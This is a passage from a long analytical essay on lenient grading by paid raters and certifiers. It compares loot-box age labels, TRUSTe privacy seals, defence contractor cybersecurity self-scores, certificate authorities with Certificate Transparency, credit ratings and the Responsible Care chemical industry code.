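The automatic questionnaire for online games, described earlier, comes from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which the ESRB, PEGI and other boards run together. A developer answers it once and gets a rating for each region.

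Xiao tested how well this worked on Google Play, the main Android app store. He randomly selected 100 popular games that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. Only 29 had the label. He then played the other 71 and found loot boxes in all of them.

IARC replied that the label had not reached Google Play until February 2022, and that games rated earlier did not need it. If so, most of the omissions were not lenient by the scheme's own standard. But IARC had not made this exemption public, so a parent would reasonably have assumed that a game without the label had no loot boxes. Xiao also found 11 unlabelled games released after February 2022, although IARC said that many of their developers had applied for ratings before then.

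In January 2023, Xiao sent IARC a list of 84 games that lacked the loot box label. By 5 February, 77 of them had it, and IARC had decided that another five did not need it. This quick correction suggests that the main problem was a lack of checking. Xiao's follow-up study, *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels*, found unsatisfactory compliance on other digital stores too.

The number of games makes careful checking difficult. The ESRB's database listed only 698 ratings for the year to September 2022, including different versions of the same game. According to a briefing by PEGI (2026), mobile stores carry several hundred thousand games, many of which change continually. Platforms where users make games carry several million. A board can ask three people to watch a video of each new boxed game, but it cannot do that for every game on these stores and platforms. *Roblox* and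 *Minecraft*, which both contain a lot of user-made material, had no loot-box label on Google Play when Xiao checked, and IARC refused to add one.

Some of the most important stores, including Apple's iOS store and Steam, the largest store for PC games, use other systems instead of PEGI ratings. The FTC reported an early version of this problem in the 2000s, when developers of mobile phone games often did not seek ESRB ratings because they sold their games through phone companies instead of shops.

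Google can remove an app whose developer misreports its content, so it could enforce the labels much as console makers do. Google also takes a share of what players spend on loot boxes, which gives it a reason to tolerate them. But console makers earn money from games too, so the number of games is probably the more important difference between them.

Fines have done little to make up for weak checks. PEGI fined Activision Blizzard €5,000 for failing to disclose the loot boxes in *Diablo Immortal*, and fined Plaion the same amount over an edition of *Hunt: Showdown*, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Activision Blizzard Plaion fined for not disclosing loot boxes*. *Diablo Immortal* made an estimated $48.9 million in its first 30 days, after the app stores took their share. At that rate, GamesIndustry.biz calculated in *Loot box disclosure fines are a joke*, the game would have earned €5,000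 in less than five minutes. It would have earned PEGI's maximum fine of €500,000 in about eight hours. Rockstar's experience suggests that removing the game from sale for a month would have been a much stronger punishment.

### The rule changes of 2026

Until 2026, neither PEGI nor the ESRB let loot boxes affect a game's age rating. A football game could sell random players for real money and still get PEGI 3, the mildest rating. In March 2026 PEGI announced that new games with paid random items would be rated at least PEGI 16 from June. Greenberg Traurig's *PEGI updates EU video game age rating system* lists other new minimum ratings, including 12 for games with time-limited offers and 18 for games with online chat that players cannot block or report.

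PEGI at first planned to leave existing games alone unless their content changed, according to Reed Smith (2026). By June it had decided to re-rate some of them from October. 焦生肉 (2026) reported in *「ガチャ」入りゲームは16歳以上対象に…！欧州PEGI、既存作品も順次更新* that the updates cover digital versions of games with low age ratings, and that PEGI wants to keep ratings consistent over time. VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) described some of the first changes.

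The re-rating is incomplete. In *EA Sports FC 27 Gets PEGI 16*, Kicevski (2026) noted that *EA Sports FC 25* still had a PEGI 3 rating, although PEGI itself listed the game as selling random items. The older rating was correct under the old standard, so PEGI was not being lenient when it awarded it. But a parent comparing the two games' ratings would wrongly conclude that the older game had no loot boxes or less concerning ones.

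The ESRB did not adopt the new age limits, according to Out of Games' *PEGI to Alter Its Age Rating System in June* (2026). Orit Michiel, who had once chaired the Motion Picture Association's ratings appeals board, replaced Vance as ESRB president in November 2026, according to 何's *ESRB 迎新總裁 前 Netflix 與 MPA 主管 Orit Michiel 接任* (2026).

### Did fear of the law keep the scheme honest?

A Supreme Court ruling offers a partial test of whether American shops enforced the ratings mainly because they feared new laws. In 2005, California passed a law restricting the sale of violent games to minors, but the courts blocked it before it took effect. In June 2011, the Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* as a violation of free speech, so other states could expect similar laws to fail. If shops had been checking ages only to avoid such laws, more children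 should have been able to buy Mature-rated games after the ruling.

The Federal Trade Commission's figures show no such increase. In its test from November 2010 to January 2011, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, 13% of children managed to buy a Mature-rated game. The figure was again 13% in its test from April to June 2012. Cinemas and music shops became stricter over the same period.

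The 2012 test could easily have missed a real increase of five percentage points if it was about the same size as the earlier one, which was based on 278 attempts to buy a game. It also took place only a year after the ruling. In 2014 Vance told GamesBeat that the ESRB's own undercover tests produced the same results as the FTC's, but that was the board's account of its own scheme.

The ruling also did not completely remove the threat. The Supreme Court's majority cited the FTC's earlier results as evidence that the voluntary system was working, so a sharp rise in sales to children would have weakened one of the industry's arguments against regulation. But courts had struck down similar laws before 2011, so shops may not have feared them much even then.

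Habit may explain some of the stability. By 2011 large shops had age checks at their tills and staff who knew the policy, and keeping these cost little. The threat of legislation could therefore have been important in getting shops to start the checks, even if they no longer needed it to continue. Nobody has measured the accuracy of the ESRB's own grading in the same way before and after 2011, so it is not known whether the grading became more lenient after the ruling.

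Loot boxes give clearer evidence that law can change a rating. From January 2023, a change in German law led the country's ratings board, the USK, to consider gambling-like features when it set age limits. The USK then gave *EA Sports FC 24* a rating of 12, although it had approved earlier games in the series for all ages. The ESRB still gave the game its usual rating of Everyone, and PEGI its usual 3, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Loot box State of Play 2023*. All three boards were rating the same game, so the legal change is the most likely reason for Germany's stricter rating.

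PEGI's reform also came as political attention to children's online safety was growing in the EU and Britain (Brandstätter, *Europe's video game age-rating body to tighten rules to address new risks*, 2026). PEGI ratings are already compulsory and legally enforced in Britain and much of the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Games with loot boxes get 16-plus age rating in Europe*, 2026). The ESRB faces less legal pressure and has kept its milder standard, though the two boards also differ in other ways. Legal pressure therefore seems to have made Europe's loot box standard stricter, but it does not ensure that developers answer the questionnaire truthfully.

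## Cybersecurity certificates, who seeks them and who can revoke trust

Customers cannot see how well a company protects its computers, whereas anyone can check a loot-box label by playing the game. The record of known breaches is incomplete and depends partly on luck. Break-ins are rare, and a careless company can go years without one because no skilled attacker has tried.

Suppose a well-protected company has a 2% chance each year of a breach that becomes public, and a badly protected one has a 6% chance. If each grader has 20 clients, a strict one whose clients are all well protected would see at least one public breach in about a third of years, while a lenient one whose clients are all badly protected would see none in 29% of years. The chance of exposure in the earlier reputation calculation would therefore be low, at least for a small grader.

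### Why untrustworthy sites wanted a privacy seal

Edelman's study of TRUSTe's privacy seals, mentioned earlier, used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose computers tested websites automatically. The computers entered a different email address in each site's forms to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this in the study.

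The sample included roughly the half million websites that were most popular according to a large American internet provider. It also included sites with a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a competing scheme linked to the Better Business Bureau.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
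| No BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a well-informed visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe the reverse was true. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had its seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

The gap remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. Sites with many features have more ways to fail an automated test, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or email forms. The association was weaker among these sites but still statistically significant.

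Adverse selection is a likely explanation, since an unknown site with something to hide may gain much more from a seal than a famous retailer would. Careful checks would keep such sites out, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices.

Edelman also suggests that customers did not learn to ignore the seal because TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later applicants could benefit from the reputation those companies had given it. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. But 28 sites are too few to show much, and the failure rate was already 2.2% for sites certified in January 1999. Edelman also had to assume that sites that were untrustworthy in 2006 had always been untrustworthy.

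BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Its better result is encouraging but uncertain. At the rate for other sites, about seven of its 287 members would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among sites with downloads or email forms, those with the BBBOnLine seal tended to be less trustworthy, though this could also be due to chance.

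The stricter scheme also attracted few customers. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, reported only 631 privacy certificates in total, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Its maximum fee was slightly lower than TRUSTe's, so price does not obviously explain the difference in uptake.

### TRUSTe's defence and its skipped checks

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also said it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", whereas SiteAdvisor sometimes erred in the other direction. A grader paid by its clients should be especially wary of erring in their favour, even though SiteAdvisor may well have been too harsh on some sites.

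Edelman named four certified sites with bad practices. TRUSTe answered that two had left the programme, that a database error had put a third on its membership list, and that the fourth would have to submit its software to a new review. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman pointed out that Maxmoolah, one of the two sites that had left, had held the seal for at least 13 months. An email address given to that site received 485 messages a week.

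TRUSTe's rules did not cover spam or intrusive software, so certifying sites that used either was not necessarily lenient. Its handling of Gratis Internet is harder to defend. TRUSTe cleared the company in 2004 after users complained, but New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million people in violation of its own privacy policy. TRUSTe says it expelled Gratis before the state sued. Edelman also counted 3,416 complaints to TRUSTe since January 2003, none of which, by TRUSTe's own account, had required a member to change anything.

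A later case is clear evidence of lenient grading. TRUSTe's website promised that it rechecked every member each year. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped these checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. According to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), TRUSTe said that the missed checks were less than 10% of those scheduled and involved clients with multiyear contracts, most of whom it had reviewed every other year. Even so, a member could keep displaying the seal after a required check was missed.

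The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that consumer groups called it far too low to deter future violations. The commission replied that it represented a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missed reviews. But returning part of the gain is a weak deterrent, especially when the practice has gone unpunished for years. In March 2015, the FTC (2015) approved the final order, which also barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, so another false promise could bring larger penalties.

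Demand for seals continued after the scandal. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports that more websites are adopting them, although consumers have become more suspicious. In its experiment with 757 people, participants who doubted a seal also trusted the company displaying it less. Consumers may therefore punish a seal, but only once they have a reason to doubt it.

### Defence contractors that score themselves

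The security scores that American defence contractors give themselves can be compared directly with those from outside assessors. Contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements and report a score to the government. A perfect score is 110, and a contractor loses one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, so the score can fall as low as -203.

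LOGZONE, a contractor in Alabama, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 110. Government assessors gave it -170 in February 2024, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle the government's case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for public money, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that the case began with the government's own audit, not a whistleblower.

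MORSECORP, another contractor, paid a $4.6 million settlement, according to Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026). It had reported a score of 104, but a consultant it hired later scored it at -142. The consultant was harsh even though MORSECORP was paying for the work, perhaps because it was advising the company privately and had no certificate to sell. MORSECORP did not correct its official score for almost a year.

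Poor compliance was common beyond these extreme cases. John Ellis, a defence official, said that only 25% of the companies his agency had assessed over several years met the requirements, according to PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program*. A company that missed some requirements could honestly report a score below 110, so the other 75% did not necessarily lie. At the same event another official, Kelly Fletcher, said self-reporting could put companies that spent money on security at a disadvantage against those that only claimed to.

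Self-reported scores have since risen quickly. In an annual survey described by MeriTalk (2026), the average rose from -12 in 2024 to 33 in 2025 and 51 in 2026. Over the same two years, the share of contractors very or extremely confident in their own score fell from 94% to 65%. The higher scores could reflect real improvements, and confidence may have fallen because contractors now understand the rules better. But the results are also consistent with companies reporting better scores than they can justify. A company that sells compliance services commissioned the survey, and a third of the 302 contractors had not submitted a score.

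The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to move away from firms vouching for themselves, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels. Contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year. At the second level, some contractors assess themselves every three years, while those with defence-related information need an accredited outside assessor. The department's own assessors evaluate contractors at the highest level.

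The first phase of the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Outside certification was due to begin a year later and reach full implementation in November 2028, according to Cooley's *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Final Rule Implementing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Contract Clause* (2025). Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that the department suspended the second phase in July 2026 but kept the self-assessments.

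The department's main reason was cost. It cited estimates that a small business would spend $593,800 on a certification that required an outside assessor, and $388,600 if it could assess itself. If the businesses behind the two figures are comparable, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor. Much of that cost presumably comes from meeting the 110 security requirements, which the department had required contractors to meet since 2016. An honest assessment would therefore be expensive for contractors that had been ignoring them.

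Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defence industry, and the department feared losing suppliers. More than half of those who responded to its request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), but many of them were companies that the programme would have graded. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, argued against loosening the standard. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

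Outside assessment would not have guaranteed honest grades either. Contractors would have hired their own assessors from an approved list, and the department's inspector general found faults in the approval process. It included no formal check that an assessor met every condition, according to Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*.

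For now, the government's own assessments and the threat of legal action are the main checks on false scores. In September 2026 Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over allegations that one of its units had not met a defence contract's security requirements, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* (2026). That is a small sum for a company of its size. The risk of losing future contracts may matter more, but only if the defence department is willing to manage without the supplier.

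### Payment cards, security products and SOC 2 reports

Three other kinds of security assessment have the same payment arrangement, and outsiders have trouble judging all of them.

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, had passed its assessment under the card industry's standard before criminals stole data on more than 100 million cards in 2008. Visa later removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. This may have been true, since a company can let its security slip after passing an inspection. But if investigators can always find an unmet requirement after a breach, no breach can be evidence against the standard, and it is hard to tell whether the original assessor was careless.

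Common Criteria is an international scheme for testing products such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer chooses and pays a licensed laboratory, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work. In 2017 researchers found that certain Infineon chips that had passed Common Criteria evaluations generated weak encryption keys. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The government review did not catch it, but the flaw was subtle and the laboratories may have done every test the scheme required, so the failure does not show that they were lenient.

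Companies that store other firms' data often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their security controls. The company being examined chooses the accounting firm and has a large say in which systems the report covers. Companies usually share these reports only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot easily compare one accounting firm's reports with another's. Private credit ratings have the same problem.

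### Website certificates and the authorities that lost them

Website certificates are the best evidence that a grader paid by the party it grades can be disciplined effectively. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must confirm that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the web address, for example by asking them to put a particular file on the site. It then signs a certificate that browsers can verify.

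Most certificate authorities charge the sites they certify, though the largest, Let's Encrypt, is a non-profit that charges nothing. A site can choose any authority that the main browsers trust. Because almost any trusted authority can issue a certificate for almost any address, one careless authority can endanger a bank that has never dealt with it.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one, issued for Google's sites, to spy on internet users, nearly all in Iran. In July DigiNotar discovered the break-in but did not tell the public. The false Google certificate came to light in late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of acceptable certificates for Google's sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it was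 bankrupt by the end of September.

Symantec's case is a better example of lenient grading than DigiNotar's, which was mainly a security failure and a cover-up. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec said its staff had created it during testing and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google quickly found more, and Symantec's further search found over 2,600 more.

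In early 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found other certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number of wrongly issued certificates at 127. Google's figure covers certificates issued under inadequate supervision, most of which may have been accurate. An authority that skips required checks is still lenient by the definition used here, even if the applicant is honest. Symantec sold its certificate business that year, and Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates completely in October 2018.

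In 2024, Entrust left thousands of certificates with a technical error in use beyond the deadline for cancelling them. The error did not help anyone impersonate a website, but Google said the incident was part of a pattern of rule-breaking and unkept promises over several years. Chrome, Firefox and Apple stopped trusting new Entrust certificates late that year, and Entrust sold the business to a competitor in 2025. Chrome also stopped trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary in 2025.

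Auditors paid by the certificate authorities did not prevent the problems at DigiNotar or Symantec, but browser makers can reject auditors as well as authorities. In 2016, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office after the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates to avoid a new security rule.

### How public logs expose bad certificates

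Google found the unauthorised certificate for its own address in a public log. Its engineers had begun designing these logs, known as Certificate Transparency, after the attacks of 2011. The system works in four steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a copy to several independent logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that does not have enough of them.
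4. Site owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that should not exist.

Chrome has required this for all new certificates since 2018, and Apple's browser adopted a similar rule the same year. Firefox followed in 2025.

A dishonest log operator might try to delete an embarrassing certificate. To prevent this, the log combines all its entries into a single short code, called a hash, by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. Changing or deleting any old entry would change the final hash, which outsiders have already recorded. Even a billion entries need only about 30 rounds of pairing, so the operator can prove that the log contains a particular certificate by supplying about 30 hashes.

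The public logs help catch wrongly issued certificates only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates covering 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025. Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring had failed. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not, so most people were not at risk.

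### Why the same payment arrangement worked differently

TRUSTe and the certificate authorities both depended on fees from the sites they certified, but errors in web certificates were much easier to find. The owner of a web address knows which certificates it requested and can recognise one it did not request. A visitor who saw a TRUSTe seal had no similar way to discover that TRUSTe had skipped that year's check.

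Browser makers also have a good reason to act on the errors, because users who lose passwords or money after a browser accepts a false certificate may blame the browser. Google, Apple and Microsoft also run websites that attackers want to impersonate. Nobody in a similar position protected visitors from TRUSTe's mistakes. Retailers and console makers can also keep an unrated game off the market, but a mild rating on a violent game does them little harm and may increase their sales.

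The Defense Department is also a gatekeeper that inaccurate grades harm directly, since foreign spies may steal its information from a poorly protected contractor. Yet it postponed outside assessment because it did not want to lose suppliers. Browser makers can be stricter with certificate authorities because a website can usually replace its certificate within hours, so excluding an authority causes much less disruption than excluding the only company that makes a certain aircraft part.

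This comparison is limited because whether someone controls a web address is a simple factual question, while a film rating or a judgement about a company's overall security leaves much more room for disagreement. The removals show that browser makers punish careless authorities, but not that the punishments made other authorities careful. Entrust repeatedly broke the rules even after seeing what happened to Symantec.

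### The power of the browser makers

Giving a few browser makers so much power creates another conflict of interest. Google makes the most popular browser and also runs its own certificate authority, so it can exclude competing authorities. Browser makers can also impose new rules when the authorities disagree. In 2019 the authorities helped defeat a proposal to limit certificates to about 13 months. Apple announced the same limit on its own a few months later, and the authorities had to comply. Shorter lifetimes reduce the time that a bad certificate remains usable, but website owners have to replace their certificates more often.

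Large authorities may get more lenient treatment. In 2011, a few months before the DigiNotar scandal, an intruder obtained nine false certificates through a partner of Comodo, a much larger authority. Browser makers blocked the certificates but continued to trust Comodo. Comodo had reported the attack promptly, which is a good reason for leniency, but removing it would also have disrupted far more websites than removing DigiNotar. Symantec's customers similarly had more than a year to replace their certificates.

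There is no clear evidence that Google removed Symantec or Entrust to help its own certificate authority. Much of the evidence against both was public, and Mozilla, which does not sell certificates, reached similar conclusions. Mozilla discusses most such cases on public forums, where an authority can defend itself and outsiders can check the facts. This openness makes an unfair removal easier to detect, but an authority that loses the argument has no independent body to appeal to.

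A 2024 European Union law limits browser makers' power by requiring browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities supervised by European governments. Hundreds of security researchers warned in 2023 that an earlier draft could stop browsers from removing a dangerous authority. The final version lets browser makers take precautions when they have well-founded security concerns, but they must notify regulators, who can order them to restore recognition.

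## Which features went with honest grading

Websites choose and pay for both privacy seals and web certificates. Browser makers removed careless certificate authorities, but TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals, skipped checks for years. The table compares these two cases with six others. M (measured) means a written rule, official record or study supports the entry, I (inferred) means the entry is a judgement from indirect evidence, and U (unknown) means nobody has good evidence.

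| Case | Fixed written standard | Who pays | Who chooses the grader | Errors become visible | Who can exclude | Threat of law | Observed leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Partly (M) | Distributor (M) | Industry body (M) | Rarely (I) | Theatres, but a mild rating does them little harm (I) | Weak now (I) | Some, for violence and for member studios (I) |
| Corporate bonds | Grades defined in words (M) | Issuer (M) | Issuer, but the two largest agencies rate most public bonds anyway (M) | Yes, over years (M) | SEC (M) | Already regulated (M) | Usually a fraction of a grade (M) |
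| Mortgage securities | Models that agencies could override (M) | Issuer (M) | Issuer (M) | Mostly in a crash (M) | SEC (I) | Weak before the crisis (I) | Severe (M) |
| Organic food | Federal rules (M) | Farm or business (M) | Farm or business (M) | Rarely (I) | USDA (M) | Already regulated (M) | Skipped checks at some certifiers (M), overall rate (U) |
| Boxed games | Partly (M) | Publisher (M) | Industry body (M) | Hidden content, sometimes (M) | Console makers and shops (M) | Strong until about 2011 (I) | Missing descriptors (M), age ratings (U) |
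| App-store games | Yes, for loot boxes (M) | No human grader to pay (I) | Nobody, as a questionnaire sets the rating (M) | Yes, to anyone who plays (M) | Store owner, which earns from loot boxes (M) | Growing in Europe (M) | Many missing labels (M), share that broke the rules (U) |
| Privacy seals | Yes, but narrow (M) | Website (M) | Website (M) | Rarely (I) | Nobody harmed by errors (I) | Slow enforcement (M) | Over 1,000 skipped checks, according to the FTC (M) |
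| Website certificates | Yes (M) | Usually the website (M) | Website (M) | Yes, in public logs (M) | Browser makers (M) | Weak (I) | Serious lapses at some authorities (M), overall rate (U) |

### Standards, payment and choice

A precise standard did not ensure strict grading. It makes leniency easier to prove, but someone still has to look for it. Whether a game sells loot boxes is a simple question of fact, yet many games that sold them lacked the label. TRUSTe skipped annual checks that it had clearly promised.

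The graded firm normally pays for grading in every row of the table except app-store games, so payment alone cannot explain why leniency was slight in corporate bonds and severe in mortgage securities. This arrangement may still make all these schemes more lenient, as S&P's switch to charging issuers suggests. The table provides no test of this, because it includes no scheme funded by the people who rely on the grades.

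Honest grading does not line up well with who chooses the grader either. Film studios cannot pick their raters, but member studios still seem to get milder ratings. Websites can pick their certificate authority, but browser makers have still disciplined several authorities. The Gujarat experiment and the Chilean vehicle tests are much better evidence about choice than this table, and both suggest that letting the graded firm choose can do a lot of harm.

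The two credit rows are the most useful comparison because many of the same agencies rated both products. Baghai and colleagues found that corporate ratings became stricter after 1985, possibly because the agencies were correcting earlier generosity. But among firms with the same rating, those hurt most by the tightening could borrow at lower interest rates, which suggests that investors thought the new standard was too strict.

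Rating agencies rated mortgage securities too highly, and the problem stayed hidden for a long time. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, followed Moody's ratings of securities built from mortgages and other loans. Moody's downgraded only 1.2% of them in 2006 but 7.2% in 2007, when the average downgrade was nearly five notches. Some of the overrating was honest error, since the agencies' models did not properly allow for many borrowers defaulting at once.

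Mistakes in corporate ratings come to light more steadily. According to S&P Global, 130 companies with an S&P rating at the start of 2024 defaulted that year, and 97 of them were already in the lowest category, CCC/C. Anyone can check whether the other 33 were graded too high.

### Visible errors and a gatekeeper they harm

Lenient grading seems less likely to last when outsiders can see the errors and a gatekeeper harmed by them can exclude the grader or the product. This combination fits the table better than payment or choice does. Website certificates have both features, and privacy seals had neither. In app stores the errors are visible, but the store owner loses little from a missing loot box label. Console makers and shops had more reason to act over hidden sexual content in a boxed game, because the scandal threatened the whole industry.

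Research on factories supports the idea that a powerful customer can make a certificate meaningful. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied Chinese firms certified under international management standards. The firms chose how closely to follow the standards based partly on how much their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected those customers to impose.

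Corporate bonds do not fit this explanation. The SEC can exclude a rating agency but does not bear the losses from inflated ratings. Corporate ratings were still only slightly inflated, perhaps because no single client mattered much to an agency.

Defence contractors (not in the table) are another exception, because false security scores harm the Defense Department but it was unwilling to lose suppliers.

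Organic certification is hard to classify. The USDA can exclude certifiers and farms, but fraud mainly hurts shoppers and honest farmers, and nobody knows how much goes undetected. It is also hard to compare schemes in general, because one that exposes its errors can look more lenient than one that hides them.

### How far eight cases can be trusted

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, which could combine in 64 ways even if each were only present or absent. Some features also tend to occur together. In both film and boxed games, for example, an industry body employs the graders and nobody can check the grades against later outcomes. Either feature could explain any difference between these schemes and credit ratings.

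A good fit could also be luck. In a table of four lenient and four strict schemes, a feature assigned to each scheme by coin toss would match the pattern of leniency, or its opposite, in at least seven of the eight rows about 7% of the time. With six such features, the chance that at least one would fit this well is about 35%. Allowing combinations of two features, as the gatekeeper explanation does, raises that chance further.

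Several of the cases are famous because somebody discovered that something had gone wrong. A scheme whose leniency stayed hidden would be less likely to become famous, so the table probably exaggerates how often people discover errors. The measures of leniency also differ, and no common scale exists for comparing a bond rating that is 0.3 notches too high with a missing loot box label or a skipped inspection.

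A change within one scheme, such as S&P's switch to charging issuers, is stronger evidence because most other things stay the same. The Gujarat experiment is stronger still because factories were randomly assigned to the new audit system, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of a single rating agency that had different financial incentives. One rated new CDO deals and the other monitored them afterwards. The rating department made more favourable assumptions about the same deals. Neither changes in the underlying loans nor the collapse of the market in 2007 explained the gap, and deals with more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. If the rating department had used the monitoring department's methods, about a fifth of the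 deals would have had an AAA tranche that failed the agency's main test.

The agency's two departments did different jobs, so incentives may not be the only reason they disagreed. Results from pollution audits or complex securities also may not apply to films.

### Responsible Care

Research on industry codes of conduct, which the table does not cover, provides further evidence. The best-studied code is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had worsened after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Responsible Care does not grade products, but membership, like a certificate, signals to the public that a firm has promised to meet certain standards.

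Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled no members for poor performance by the late 1990s.

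King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used emissions data that 3,606 factories reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, which is consistent with adverse selection. After the programme began, the yearly rate of reduction in toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar firms, but this difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had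 done harm.

The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully report progress even if the programme had caused none of it.

Firms with the most difficulty reducing pollution may have joined to get advice, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raised this problem and tried to solve it by predicting membership from conditions at a firm's other factories. Strict local rules in New Jersey, for example, might persuade a company to join without directly affecting pollution at its Louisiana factory.

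An early draft of their study found no average reduction in pollution intensity, and increases of 7–9% in some versions of the test. The published study, covering 1988 to 2001, estimated that membership raised a factory's toxic pollution by 15.9%. The size of the estimated effect depends on the method and data.

The same researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 factories each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 factories. Firms may have followed the safety advice more closely because an accident is easy to see and costs the firm money, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours.

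Members may have benefited even without reducing pollution. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical firm's accidents did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. That helps explain why firms would support a weak programme.

The industry responded to criticism by changing the programme. In 2002 it said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification.

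Two studies used the 2005 change to test whether outside certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) examined 821 factories and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small improvement, and the certifiers may have checked procedures that had little influence on emissions or accidents. Still, they are good evidence that adding an outside checker does not automatically make a voluntary scheme effective.

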